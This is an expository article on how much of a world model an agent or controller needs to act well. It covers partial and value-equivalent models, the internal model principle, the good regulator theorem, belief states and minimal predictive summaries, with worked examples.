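# How Much World Model Competence Requires: Value-Equivalent and Decision-Sufficient Models

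## What counts as a world model, and what is a partial one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that predicts how an environment responds to the actions of an agent, meaning a program or robot that pursues a goal. For a chess program, the rules of chess are a world model. For a robot, a world model could be a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the current one and a motor command. Agents use such predictions to compare courses of action before choosing one, or to practise on simulated experience when real experience is slow or expensive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943, before artificial intelligence was a field, that living things carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try actions out on them first. Around 1990,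 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought this idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

Every world model leaves something out. A forecaster's model of the atmosphere can omit individual leaves and rooftops without making the forecast less accurate. An agent can often act well with a model that includes only what is relevant to its decisions. Which facts about its environment must an agent represent to act well? The answer matters to engineers because a small model is easier to learn and to plan with. It also matters to anyone who has to live alongside the agent, because the agent cannot consider what its model omits when it plans.

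The term "world model" is widely used, but researchers don't agree on what it means. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, describe a vision researcher who judges a world model by how good its generated frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher who judges it by whether an agent performs better with it. Both can report strong progress, but their results aren't comparable. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a narrower definition that requires predictions of what follows an action and excludes representations of only the current state. By their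 standard, a network whose activations encode the position of every piece on a game board would have a world model only if it also encoded how each move changes the board. The narrower definition suits the question better because an agent choosing between actions needs to know what each one will lead to.

### A robot, a desk and a vase

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A robot stands at a door and must reach a desk. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the desk and no other reward. The robot can go straight to the desk in one step, breaking a vase on the way, or take two steps through a hallway and leave the vase alone. There are three locations (door, hallway, desk), and the vase is either whole or broken, so the environment has six states.

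This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states and actions with next-state probabilities and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. How the robot reached the hallway doesn't affect what happens next. In this example every next-state probability is 0 or 1, but in general an action may have several possible outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The only entry that matters in the robot's policy is the one for the door.

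Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. This is usually done with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the interaction stops. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 1, because the reward comes on the first step, and the long route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With γ = 1, the two routes would tie.

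The numbers 1 and 0.9 are values. The value function of a policy assigns to each state the expected discounted sum of future rewards from that state onward, and the standard way to compute it is the Bellman operator. Given any function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator for a policy π produces a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ]

Here r(s, A) is the expected reward for action A in state s, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over actions A drawn from the policy and next states S′ drawn from the environment. The operator replaces a state's value with the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the policy that uses the hallway, starting with v = 0 everywhere, one application gives the hallway a value of 1 and leaves the door at 0. A second gives the door a value of 0.9, and further applications change nothing. In general,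 repeated application converges to the policy's true value function from any starting values.

A planner that uses this formula has to know the environment's rewards and next-state probabilities. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a model as the pair m = (r, p), where r gives the rewards and p the next-state probabilities. An agent rarely has the true pair, so a model-based agent learns estimates of both and puts them into the formula. A model-free agent learns values or actions directly from experience, with no explicit component that predicts the environment. Richens and colleagues count only the probabilities as the world model, because the agents in their theorem receive their goals from outside, and they set a limit on the error in each probability.

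Regret is the shortfall between an agent's performance and the best achievable performance. A robot that takes the hallway has a regret of 0.1, and one that tosses a fair coin at the door has a regret of 0.05. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a normalised version, δ = 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the best possible one. An agent half as successful as it could be therefore scores 0.5, whether the task is easy or hard. The task family is the set of goals or reward functions used to judge the agent, and the robot's family has only one member. A bound on regret can hold for every task in the family, as Richens and colleagues assume, or only on average across it, as Nayebi assumes. The average version is much easier for a real agent to satisfy, because an agent that succeeds at most tasks and fails one completely has low average regret but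 the highest possible maximum regret.

### What a partial model leaves out

Reward in the example depends only on location, so a model that tracks the three locations but not the vase assigns 1 and 0.9 to the two routes, just as the full six-state model does. A robot planning with either model therefore makes the same choice.

The three-location model is partial because it leaves the vase out of the state. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models like this, which predict only some parts of the state, from models that predict the outcomes of only some state-action pairs. A model that covered the direct route but not the hallway would be of the second kind. That omission would be riskier, since the robot could not then compare the routes.

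Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, give a formal account of models that drop parts of the state. They describe each state by a list of features and call a model partial if it uses only some of them. The relevant features are those necessary and sufficient for a model whose optimal plans are also optimal in the real environment, and a minimal model uses only these. In their example, a squirrel must cross a row of sixteen cells to reach a nut while a hawk patrols overhead at five times its speed. The squirrel can shelter under bushes, so timing matters. The relevant features are the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction, so a minimal model omits the cloud, the wind and the weather.

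Alver and Precup call their models value-equivalent, but Grimm and colleagues, who introduced that principle, require the model's Bellman updates to match the environment's for a stated set of policies and functions. Alver and Precup require only that planning in the model yields an optimal policy, so their first theorem, that an agent planning with such a model loses no value, nearly restates the definition. The benefit of these models is that planning takes less computation. One sweep of value iteration, a standard planning method that applies a Bellman update to every state, takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the robot, that means 36 units of work per action with the vase and 9 without it. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states and quadruples the work, so ten irrelevant features multiply it by about a million.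 Alver and Precup also bound the loss from planning with transition probabilities estimated from limited data, and the bound tightens as the set of features shrinks.

A model's average prediction error can fall steadily without the model becoming more useful for acting, which is another reason to be selective about what it predicts. Murphy describes a model with limited capacity that learns to predict images. Getting the background right reduces its average error more than getting a small moving object right, so training favours the background, even when the agent has to catch or avoid the object.

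All of this assumes that a person or training process has picked the right things to keep. If the squirrel's model omits the hawk's direction, accuracy about the weather can't make up for it. Khetarpal and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated robot arm that stacked three blocks. They gave the planner a perfect simulator and a separate filter that selected which actions to consider. When the filter made mistakes and the planner could do only a little searching, the arm failed badly despite the perfect simulator.

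The features a partial model must capture also depend on the task. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that, for robots, a state that is good enough for ranking one policy's actions may be inadequate for estimating forces or pursuing another objective. Similarly, if the reward depends on keeping the vase whole, the vase becomes a relevant feature. A claim that a partial model is adequate is therefore incomplete unless it names a task family.

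### Useful, sufficient, necessary

The claims that a world model is useful, that it is sufficient, and that it is necessary each need their own evidence, but people often confuse them.

A model is useful if an agent learns faster or performs better with it than without it. The usual argument for models is that they reduce how much an agent must interact with the real environment. As Murphy explains, agents that learn values or policies directly may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when each one wears out a robot or takes an hour. An agent with a learned model can do some of its trial and error inside the model. But having a model doesn't always help. In the experiments in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents built on vision-language models could consult a world model as a tool, and they generally did worse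 when prompts required them to consult it than when they could choose whether to. The agents tested date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may use the tool better.

A model is sufficient if it holds enough information to choose an optimal action for every task in the family. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, argue that a perfect model is sufficient because an agent can use it to predict the outcome of each possible action and choose the best. They note that this sets aside whether the computation is tractable. That matters a great deal, because an agent may have the information it needs but lack the time to use it. The rules of chess, for example, are sufficient for perfect play, but no one has ever played perfectly by searching through them.

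A model is necessary if no agent could perform that well without it or something that carries the same information. This is the strongest of the three claims, and it does not follow from sufficiency. As Nayebi points out, classical results show that optimal control can use a world model, or a running estimate of a hidden state, but not that it must. Necessity is false for the robot's single task, since a robot with the one-line rule "at the door, go straight" has zero regret and predicts nothing. Recent theorems establish necessity by requiring much more than success at one task. Richens and colleagues prove it for agents that do well across a sufficiently diverse set of goals with several steps each. They also prove that it fails for agents whose goals all concern the next step, because such an agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

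### Information in a policy and a component that plans

Even if a theorem of this sort applies, we still have to ask what the agent must have. In the one-line rule example, an observer who knows that the robot acts optimally and sees it go straight can conclude that the direct route is worth at least as much as the hallway. The policy therefore carries information about the environment, but no part of the robot computes or stores the values of routes. The observer made the inference, and could not have concluded anything in particular from the rule without knowing that the robot acts optimally.

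Harwood and colleagues measure how much of this information there is. They draw an environment at random, with n states and m actions in each, and take a deterministic policy that is optimal for a single reward function, which can be any that varies between states. The policy carries exactly n log m bits about the environment. With six states and two actions, that is 6 bits, whereas fully describing the transition probabilities takes 60 real numbers. Competence at one task therefore implies some information about the world, but very little, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form it takes inside the agent.

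Competence at many goals implies far more of a world model. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that presents an agent with a series of either-or goals and reconstructs approximate transition probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the reconstruction is less accurate. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent may or may not use to plan. Chu and colleagues instead use "world model" to mean a component that answers queries from a separate planner or policy.

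The difference shows when the direct route is blocked and the robot is told so. A robot with a planning component can correct one entry in its model, recompute its route, and set off through the hallway. The robot with the one-line rule will keep trying the blocked route until someone retrains it or rewrites the rule, because it has no entry to correct. An agent may also hold an accurate model but plan badly with it, so that its choices reveal little of what it has learned. Richens and colleagues point out that, in such a case, a researcher who examines the network's internal activations may find knowledge that their own method would miss, because it uses only behaviour.

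## What does control theory force into a controller?

In the 1970s, control engineers proved that a machine that regulates perfectly must contain a model of part of its surroundings. Regulation means holding some quantity at a target despite disturbances, as cruise control holds a car's speed on hills. Engineers call the thing under control the plant (the car), the device that adjusts it the controller, and the outside source of disturbances and targets the exosystem (the hills and the driver's chosen speed). The exosystem affects the plant, but the controller can't affect the exosystem.

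Francis and Wonham (1975) proved the internal model principle for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, and they published a companion paper in 1976. Under this principle, any controller that brings the error to zero, even after small changes in the plant, must use feedback from the quantity it regulates. Its feedback loop must also include a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets.

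The motion of a linear system is a sum of simple patterns called modes, such as constants, sine waves, and exponential growth or decay. The controller needs a copy of only the exosystem's persistent modes, the ones that don't die away. Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, calls these the signal generator's "unstable dynamics", a term that in this literature includes constants and steady oscillations.

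### A worked example

Let y be the gap between the plant's output and its target, u the controller's action and d the disturbance. Suppose the gap changes at the rate

y′ = −y + u + d

With no control and a constant disturbance d = 1, the gap y settles at 1. A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the gap, so u = −Ky, where K is the gain. The gap stops changing when 0 = −(1 + K)y + d, which gives y = d/(1 + K). With K = 9 the remaining gap is 0.1, and with K = 99 it is 0.01. No finite gain removes the gap completely, because the controller has to keep pushing to cancel the disturbance, and it pushes only while there is a gap.

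An integrator solves this by accumulating past error. It adds a variable z, with z′ = 9y, and sets u = −9y − z. The system can come to rest only when z stops changing, which requires y = 0. At that point z equals 1, the size of the disturbance, and u cancels the disturbance exactly. If the disturbance begins while the system is at rest, the error rises to about 0.08 and falls below 0.001 within five time units. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that engineers already understood in the 1930s that feedback alone makes the error small only at high gain, whereas feedback with an internal model removes it at moderate gain.

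An integrator counts as a model of a constant disturbance because, when the error is zero, its state follows z′ = 0, the same equation as the disturbance, d′ = 0. This is also why the controller needs one. Under perfect regulation the error signal is zero, so the controller receives no information from outside, yet it must keep producing −d indefinitely. It therefore has to generate that signal itself, and since d could be any constant, it needs a component that can hold any constant.

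The same reasoning applies to a sine wave. If d = sin t, the controller with the integrator leaves an error that oscillates with an amplitude of about 0.08. To keep cancelling the disturbance when the error is zero, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency without any input. The controller x₁′ = x₂ + 9y, x₂′ = −x₁, with u = −9y − x₁, has such a part. When y is zero, x₁ and x₂ continue to trace sine waves of frequency 1, with the amplitude and phase set by earlier errors. If the disturbance is sin 1.1t, the frequencies don't match, and this controller leaves an error of amplitude 0.02.

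A decaying disturbance such as d = e^(−t) requires no model. Under plain proportional control with K = 9, the gap becomes about a ninth the size of the disturbance and goes to zero with it.

Without the requirement that regulation survive changes in the plant, the controller would not need an integrator. If it could measure d directly, it could set u = −d and keep the error at zero with no integrator and no memory. But if the actuator then lost a tenth of its strength, so that the plant received 0.9u, a disturbance of 1 would leave an error of 0.1. With the integrator, z would rise to 1.11 and the error would return to zero. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, a system whose output is the same for every input. Such a system regulates perfectly and contains no model, so any version of the principle needs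 a condition that excludes it.

### What the principle leaves out

The integral controller contains no estimate of how quickly the gap closes on its own or how strongly u affects it. The designer must know enough about the plant to choose gains that keep the loop stable, but the controller doesn't have to simulate the plant. In an example from *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of course notes from KTH, a plant with three parameters must follow a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance. By the internal model principle, the controller needs an integrator and an oscillator, which have three variables in total and don't depend on the plant's parameters.

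A controller can perform well, though not perfectly, without an internal model. The proportional controller with K = 99 removes 99% of the error and has no internal model. A commenter on Alfred Harwood's blog post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects to talk of necessary models because a room thermostat regulates temperature without one. This is consistent with the internal model principle, since a simple thermostat keeps the temperature within a band rather than exactly at the target.

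For a nonlinear plant, the internal model has to reflect some of the plant's behaviour as well as the disturbance. The controller must generate whatever action cancels the disturbance. In a linear plant that action has the same modes as the disturbance, but in a nonlinear plant it can have a different shape, which depends on the plant. Bin and colleagues also report that if a nonlinear plant may change in arbitrary ways, no controller with finitely many variables can guarantee zero error.

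Biologists use the principle in the other direction, to predict what they should find inside an organism. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food by responding to changes in nutrient concentration, and it adapts to any constant level. The principle suggests looking for an integrator, and Bin and colleagues describe one in which chemical tags on a receptor accumulate the difference between a signalling protein's activity and its normal level. A cell has no clear division between plant and controller, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply. Sontag's *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* (2003) therefore replaces the robustness condition with a requirement that the output respond to sudden changes in the input. This requirement also excludes the system with the constant output.

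Wonham's 2018 note gives a version of the internal model principle for systems with finitely many states, using only sets and functions. Its main assumption is that the controller receives outside input only when the system is off target. The conclusion is that while the system is on target, the controller's states correspond one to one with the exosystem's and change in step with them.

That is a weak sense of "model". Harwood, in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, compares it to two accurate clocks in different towns. Each clock's state corresponds to the other's, so each models the other in this sense, but moving the hands of one doesn't change the other. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, show that one can interpret such a controller as a Bayesian filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of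 something hidden and revises it as observations arrive. But observations never revise this filter's estimate as it moves forward in time.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a broader claim earlier, in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they argued that regulators in general, including the brain, must model what they regulate.

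In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in a random state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

The proof has two steps. First, a regulator that chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes in the same state isn't optimal, because always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example in which such a regulator produces one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6. Removing the random choice lowers the entropy from 0.65 bits to zero. Second, if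 two actions in the same state lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same state, which makes R a function of S.

This conclusion is much weaker than the title. As Harwood points out, a constant is also a function of S. Suppose a storeroom stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its shutters are closed. A regulator that always keeps them closed has zero entropy and is very simple, but its action carries no information about the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. Harwood cites Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that would count as an excellent regulator because it reliably holds a room at 350°F.

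Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, but call these regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their theorem doesn't include time, so its "model" is a table of responses that predicts nothing. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

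### One summary for many decisions

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also criticizes the proof for letting the regulator observe S directly. The regulator then has nothing to infer, and one that copied its input would count as a model.

Wentworth's repair changes the setup so that the regulator has to store information before it knows what the information is for. It first receives some data X that bears on the hidden state S. It keeps a summary M of X and loses the rest. Then a second piece of data, Y, determines which decision problem it faces, and it acts on M and Y alone. Wentworth imposes four conditions:

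- The regulator's decisions maximise expected utility.
- Information arrives in two stages, so the regulator must keep some of it until it acts.
- The summary M holds as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- Whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one possible Y makes the best decision differ between them.

Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probabilities of the hidden states given the first data.

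Suppose an agent looks at the sky in the morning and writes a note, and in the afternoon it has only the note. Three different skies imply a 30%, 60% and 70% chance of rain. If the only afternoon decision is whether to pay 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, the note needs to record only whether the chance is above one half, so the second and third skies can share a note. But if the price might also be 65 pence, the note must distinguish them, because at that price the agent should buy after the third sky and refuse after the second. If any price is possible, the note has to record the probability itself. If a fourth sky also implies 60%, the note shouldn't distinguish it from the second, because doing so would use memory without improving any decision.

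This is an improvement because a constant summary no longer meets the conditions. Together with optimal decisions, the fourth condition forces the summary to contain at least the posterior, and the storage condition only removes the excess. Wentworth assumes that the summary exists and derives what information it must contain, however encoded, so the theorem doesn't show that agents develop a separate memory of this kind.

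A forum reply, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, calls these results close to trivial. It argues that the repair follows almost at once from a known fact about minimal summaries, and that an agent needs to model only the utility of its options. In an MDP, a good value function is enough, so these theorems don't conflict with the success of model-free agents. The reply also derives the internal model principle in a few lines of algebra and concludes that it shows only that two notions of "containing a model" are equivalent. In a comment below, Wentworth appears to accept this view of the original theorem and, to some extent, of the repair.

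The objection holds for a single, fixed task. In the weather example with one price, the agent only needs to know whether the ticket is worth buying. But with many possible prices, it needs to know the value of buying at each one, and those values together determine the probability of rain, however easy that is to prove.

Later in 2021, Wentworth named results of this type "selection theorems". *Selection Theorems* uses the term for any result about what kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution, machine-learning training or market competition, will favour in a broad class of environments. It lists the good regulator theorem and its repair as examples. Here the term is used more narrowly, for a result that derives facts about an agent's internal structure from the fact that it performs well. Harwood examined whether the internal model principle could serve as a selection theorem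 for agents and concluded that it would need a lot of work, partly because its conditions don't require the controller to affect anything.

### Persistent modes and relevant features

A controller's persistent modes are analogous to the features an agent needs for its decisions. A regulator can ignore a decaying disturbance, much as the robot in the earlier example can ignore the vase, because neither affects the score. In both cases, this depends on how the score works. Under the internal model principle, only the error that remains in the long run counts. If the error along the way also counted, a controller could do better by anticipating the decaying disturbance.

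If a linear plant's error has to reach zero and stay there despite small changes in the plant, its controller must provably represent whatever continues to affect its score. Wentworth proves a version of this claim for agents that make optimal decisions from a summary of minimal size. For an agent that learns, makes some mistakes and changes its environment as it acts, the claim is only a suggestion. The exosystem doesn't react to the controller, so even a perfect copy of it can't predict the effects of an action, as a world model must. The theorems that derive transition probabilities from competence at many goals have to start from different assumptions.

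## What must an agent remember to decide well?

Most agents know less about their situation than the robot in the earlier example, which knows exactly where it is and whether the vase is whole. A camera doesn't show what is behind a wall, and a doctor sees symptoms rather than the infection that causes them. Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. A single observation is often not enough to act on, so the agent has to use its history, the record of all its observations and actions so far. That record grows at every step, so in practice the agent needs a summary of it.

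### Ten flips of a coin

Statisticians studied this problem first. A statistic is any function of some data, and it is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once you know the statistic, you can learn nothing more about that quantity from the rest of the data. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), a paper on simulated environments for testing AI agents, traces the idea of a sufficient statistic to Ronald Fisher in 1922.

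Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, and you don't know its bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. The number of heads is sufficient for the bias, because the order of the flips adds no information about it. If seven flips were heads, for example, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, whatever the bias.

The full sequence of 10 flips is also sufficient, but it contains more information than necessary. A sufficient statistic is minimal if you can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. You can construct one by grouping all data that lead to the same conclusions about the unknown quantity and recording only the group. For the coin, the groups are the 11 possible counts of heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, all 11 counts are equally likely, and storing the count takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits for writing down the sequence.

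An agent may need to remember even less. A summary of the history is sufficient for a set of decisions if the agent can choose an optimal action in each one using only the summary. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) uses a similar notion, in which a summary only has to be sufficient for one chosen function of the history, such as the value of each policy.

Suppose the agent must now bet at even odds on the eleventh flip. After k heads in ten flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/12, so the agent should bet on heads if k is above five and on tails if it is below. Either bet is equally good when k is five, so one bit of memory is enough to record which bet to make.

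If the odds offered can vary, the agent needs the full count again, just as the note about the sky had to record more when the rain ticket's price could vary. The 11 counts imply chances of heads of 1/12, 2/12 and so on up to 11/12. If a ticket that pays £1 on heads can have ten possible prices, one in each gap between those chances, the summary has to distinguish all 11 counts, which takes 3.5 bits.

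Repeated bets also require more memory than a single bet. Suppose the agent bets at even odds on every flip. Knowing which side is ahead is enough to choose the next bet, but not to tell which side will be ahead after more flips are seen. Two tails erase a 6 to 4 lead for heads, but leave heads well ahead if it led by 9 to 1. The agent therefore has to remember which side leads and by how much, but not how many flips there have been.

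### The belief state

In a POMDP, the standard summary is the belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the history. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, began this line of work. In the same year, Charlotte Striebel defined sufficient statistics for optimal control. After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′:

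b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each hidden state after the action, and multiplying by the first factor gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. The update uses only the old belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent can discard the rest of its history.

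*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gives an example with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and a move off either end leaves it in place. The action "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, the agent knows the position. After one float, the rightmost position and the one next to it are equally likely. After two, the probabilities, from the right, are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An agent that remembered only its last few steps would sometimes get these probabilities wrong, because the last reset could have happened before those steps.

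The belief determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of the next belief, so it can serve as the state of a new MDP, which the agent observes fully. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two hidden states. Smallwood and Sondik addressed this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) by proving that, with finitely many steps left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief.

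Consider a plan that specifies an action after every possible series of observations. Its expected payoff is the average of its payoffs in the different hidden states, weighted by the agent's belief about which state it is in. With two hidden states, plotting that payoff against the belief gives a straight line. The best achievable payoff at each belief is the highest of these lines. There are finitely many plans, so a single plan is best across a whole range of beliefs. An agent that has chosen a plan can follow it to the end without tracking its belief.

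So the belief is sufficient, but an agent may be able to act just as well without it. Nayebi gives conditions under which an agent does need a memory resembling a belief to achieve low regret.

When the exact belief is too large to maintain, an agent has to approximate it. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (posted online in 2013) uses the value function to find which correlations between parts of the state the agent can ignore with little or no harm to its decisions. It argues against aiming only to stay as close as possible to the true belief. *Finding Approximate POMDP solutions Through Belief Compression* (2011) describes a later method by Poupart and Boutilier that distinguishes two beliefs only if they have different values.

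### Predictions instead of hidden states

An agent needs a model of the hidden states to compute a belief, and it may have no good way to learn one. Littman and colleagues instead build the summary from predictions about observable events. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction as the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions determine the predictions for all other tests.

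In the five-position example, two tests are enough: "reset and observe 1" and "float, observe 0, reset and observe 1". Just after a reset, their probabilities are 1 and 0.5. After one float they are both 0.5, and after two they are 0.5 and 0.375. No pair ever repeats, so the agent can tell from the two probabilities how many floats there have been since the last reset, which is all it needs to know.

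Updating these two numbers requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues give a construction that uses five tests if every prediction must be a weighted sum of those in the set. They prove that a linear version never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP model has hidden states. If that model has n hidden states, each test has a list of n probabilities, one for each state. At most n of these lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of the independent ones. The same weights give the other tests' predictions from those of the independent tests. When an environment consists of several independent parts, the number of tests appears to grow only in proportion to the number of parts, while the number of hidden states grows exponentially.

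Littman and colleagues consider only prediction, not reward, so their representation includes everything that affects future observations, whether or not it matters for a task.

### Approximate information states

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, bring reward into the definition. They call a summary of the history an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

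- It gives the same expected reward as the full history.
- It gives the same probabilities for the next summary as the full history.

They prove that an agent can plan optimally using any such summary. The summary has to predict its own next value, but not the next observation. In the earlier example, the robot's location meets both conditions, although it can't predict whether the camera will show a broken vase. A belief state also meets them. For a machine that wears out between inspections, a simpler summary does too. It consists of the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then, and the agent can use it without knowing how fast the machine wears.

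The two conditions are stricter than optimal decisions require. In the repeated coin bets, a lead of one head makes heads the better bet whether there have been 1 or 11 flips. But the chance of heads is 2/3 after 1 flip and 7/13, or about 54%, after 11. The lead alone is enough to choose the best bet but not to compute its expected winnings, so it fails the first condition.

A learned summary will rarely meet either condition exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow an error of up to ε in the expected reward and up to δ in the probabilities of the next summary. They call the result an approximate information state. If the agent plans as though the summary were exact, its loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history is at most

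2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, and ρ measures how much an error in the predicted summary can change the estimated value. Each step adds an error of at most ε + γρδ, so the discounted sum over all future steps is at most (ε + γρδ)/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overestimate the value of its chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε and δ are both 0.01, and δ measures the total absolute difference in probabilities. With γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, ρ is at most 5, and the loss is at most 1.1. With γ = 0.99, values can reach 100 and the bound is 101, which is more than any policy could lose. The bound also requires the errors to stay within ε and δ for every history. Training usually reduces an average error over the histories in the data, so a low training error doesn't show that this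 requirement is met.

### The smallest model of an environment

Rosas and colleagues ask how small a simulated environment can be if no agent, however capable, could distinguish it from the original. Such a simulator must give the right probability for every sequence of outcomes under every sequence of actions, but its hidden states don't have to resemble the original's.

Merging hidden states that behave alike can shrink a simulator, but Rosas and colleagues show that it doesn't always produce the smallest model. Suppose a simulator has two hidden states that behave differently, and a third that behaves exactly like a fair coin toss between them. No two of the three behave alike, so merging removes none of them. But the third is redundant, because the simulator could toss the coin and enter one of the other two.

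We can detect this sort of redundancy by listing the probability that each hidden state gives to every possible run of outcomes, then counting how many of these lists are linearly independent. If the count equals the number of states, no smaller simulator exists. If it is lower, the model can always be reduced to that many states, provided that the "probabilities" of hidden states may be negative. The reduced model still gives correct probabilities for outcomes, but it is hard to interpret, and a hidden state can't be sampled with a negative probability. For some environments, no simulator with ordinary probabilities has that few states.

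The result is simpler for what Rosas and colleagues call predictive models, whose states contain only information from the past, so an agent could compute them as it goes along. The smallest predictive model, the ε-transducer, groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for future outcomes under every future course of action. It is the minimal sufficient statistic of the history for predicting the future. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states that behave alike reduces every predictive model to the ε-transducer.

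The smallest predictive model can be much larger than the smallest simulator. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. A simulator needs only two hidden states, one for each bias, and picks one at the start. An agent watching the flips can't see which it picked, so its best prediction depends on the lead of heads over tails. That lead can be any whole number, positive or negative, so the predictive model has infinitely many states.

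### What a decision needs

The smallest predictive model is sufficient for any task whose rewards depend on future observations and actions. But it has to include everything predictable, even a television that has no bearing on the task. An agent with a narrower set of tasks can often decide well with a much smaller model.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out one such case exactly. Suppose a robot has two ways to push an object across a table, and the cost is the squared distance between where the object stops, Y, and a goal point g. The expected cost of a push is

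E‖Y‖² − 2g · E[Y] + ‖g‖²

The last term is the same for both pushes, so it cancels when the robot compares them. That leaves the difference in E‖Y‖² (one number) and the difference in average stopping point (two numbers). With these three numbers, the robot can identify the better push for every goal on the table, however complicated its uncertainty about the object's weight or friction. Meng and colleagues prove that three is the minimum only for summaries that compute the cost difference by multiplying and adding in this way, so another kind of summary might identify the better push with fewer.

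Some of the agent's loss may come from information that is missing from its history, which no summary of that history can supply. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first push is better by 1 and a 30% chance that the second is better by 2. The robot should choose the first, and its expected loss compared with a robot that sees the full state is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. But if the same push is best in every state consistent with the history, the robot loses nothing by not knowing the state.

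In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory networks use when trained to imitate an expert controller rather than to maximise reward. In one task, a simulated robot handled an object whose hidden mass could take one of up to 512 values. The mass affected how the arm moved but never what the expert did. During the grasp, the network's memory held at most 0.1 bits, however many masses were possible. When they also trained the network to identify the mass, its memory grew to as much as 8.71 bits.

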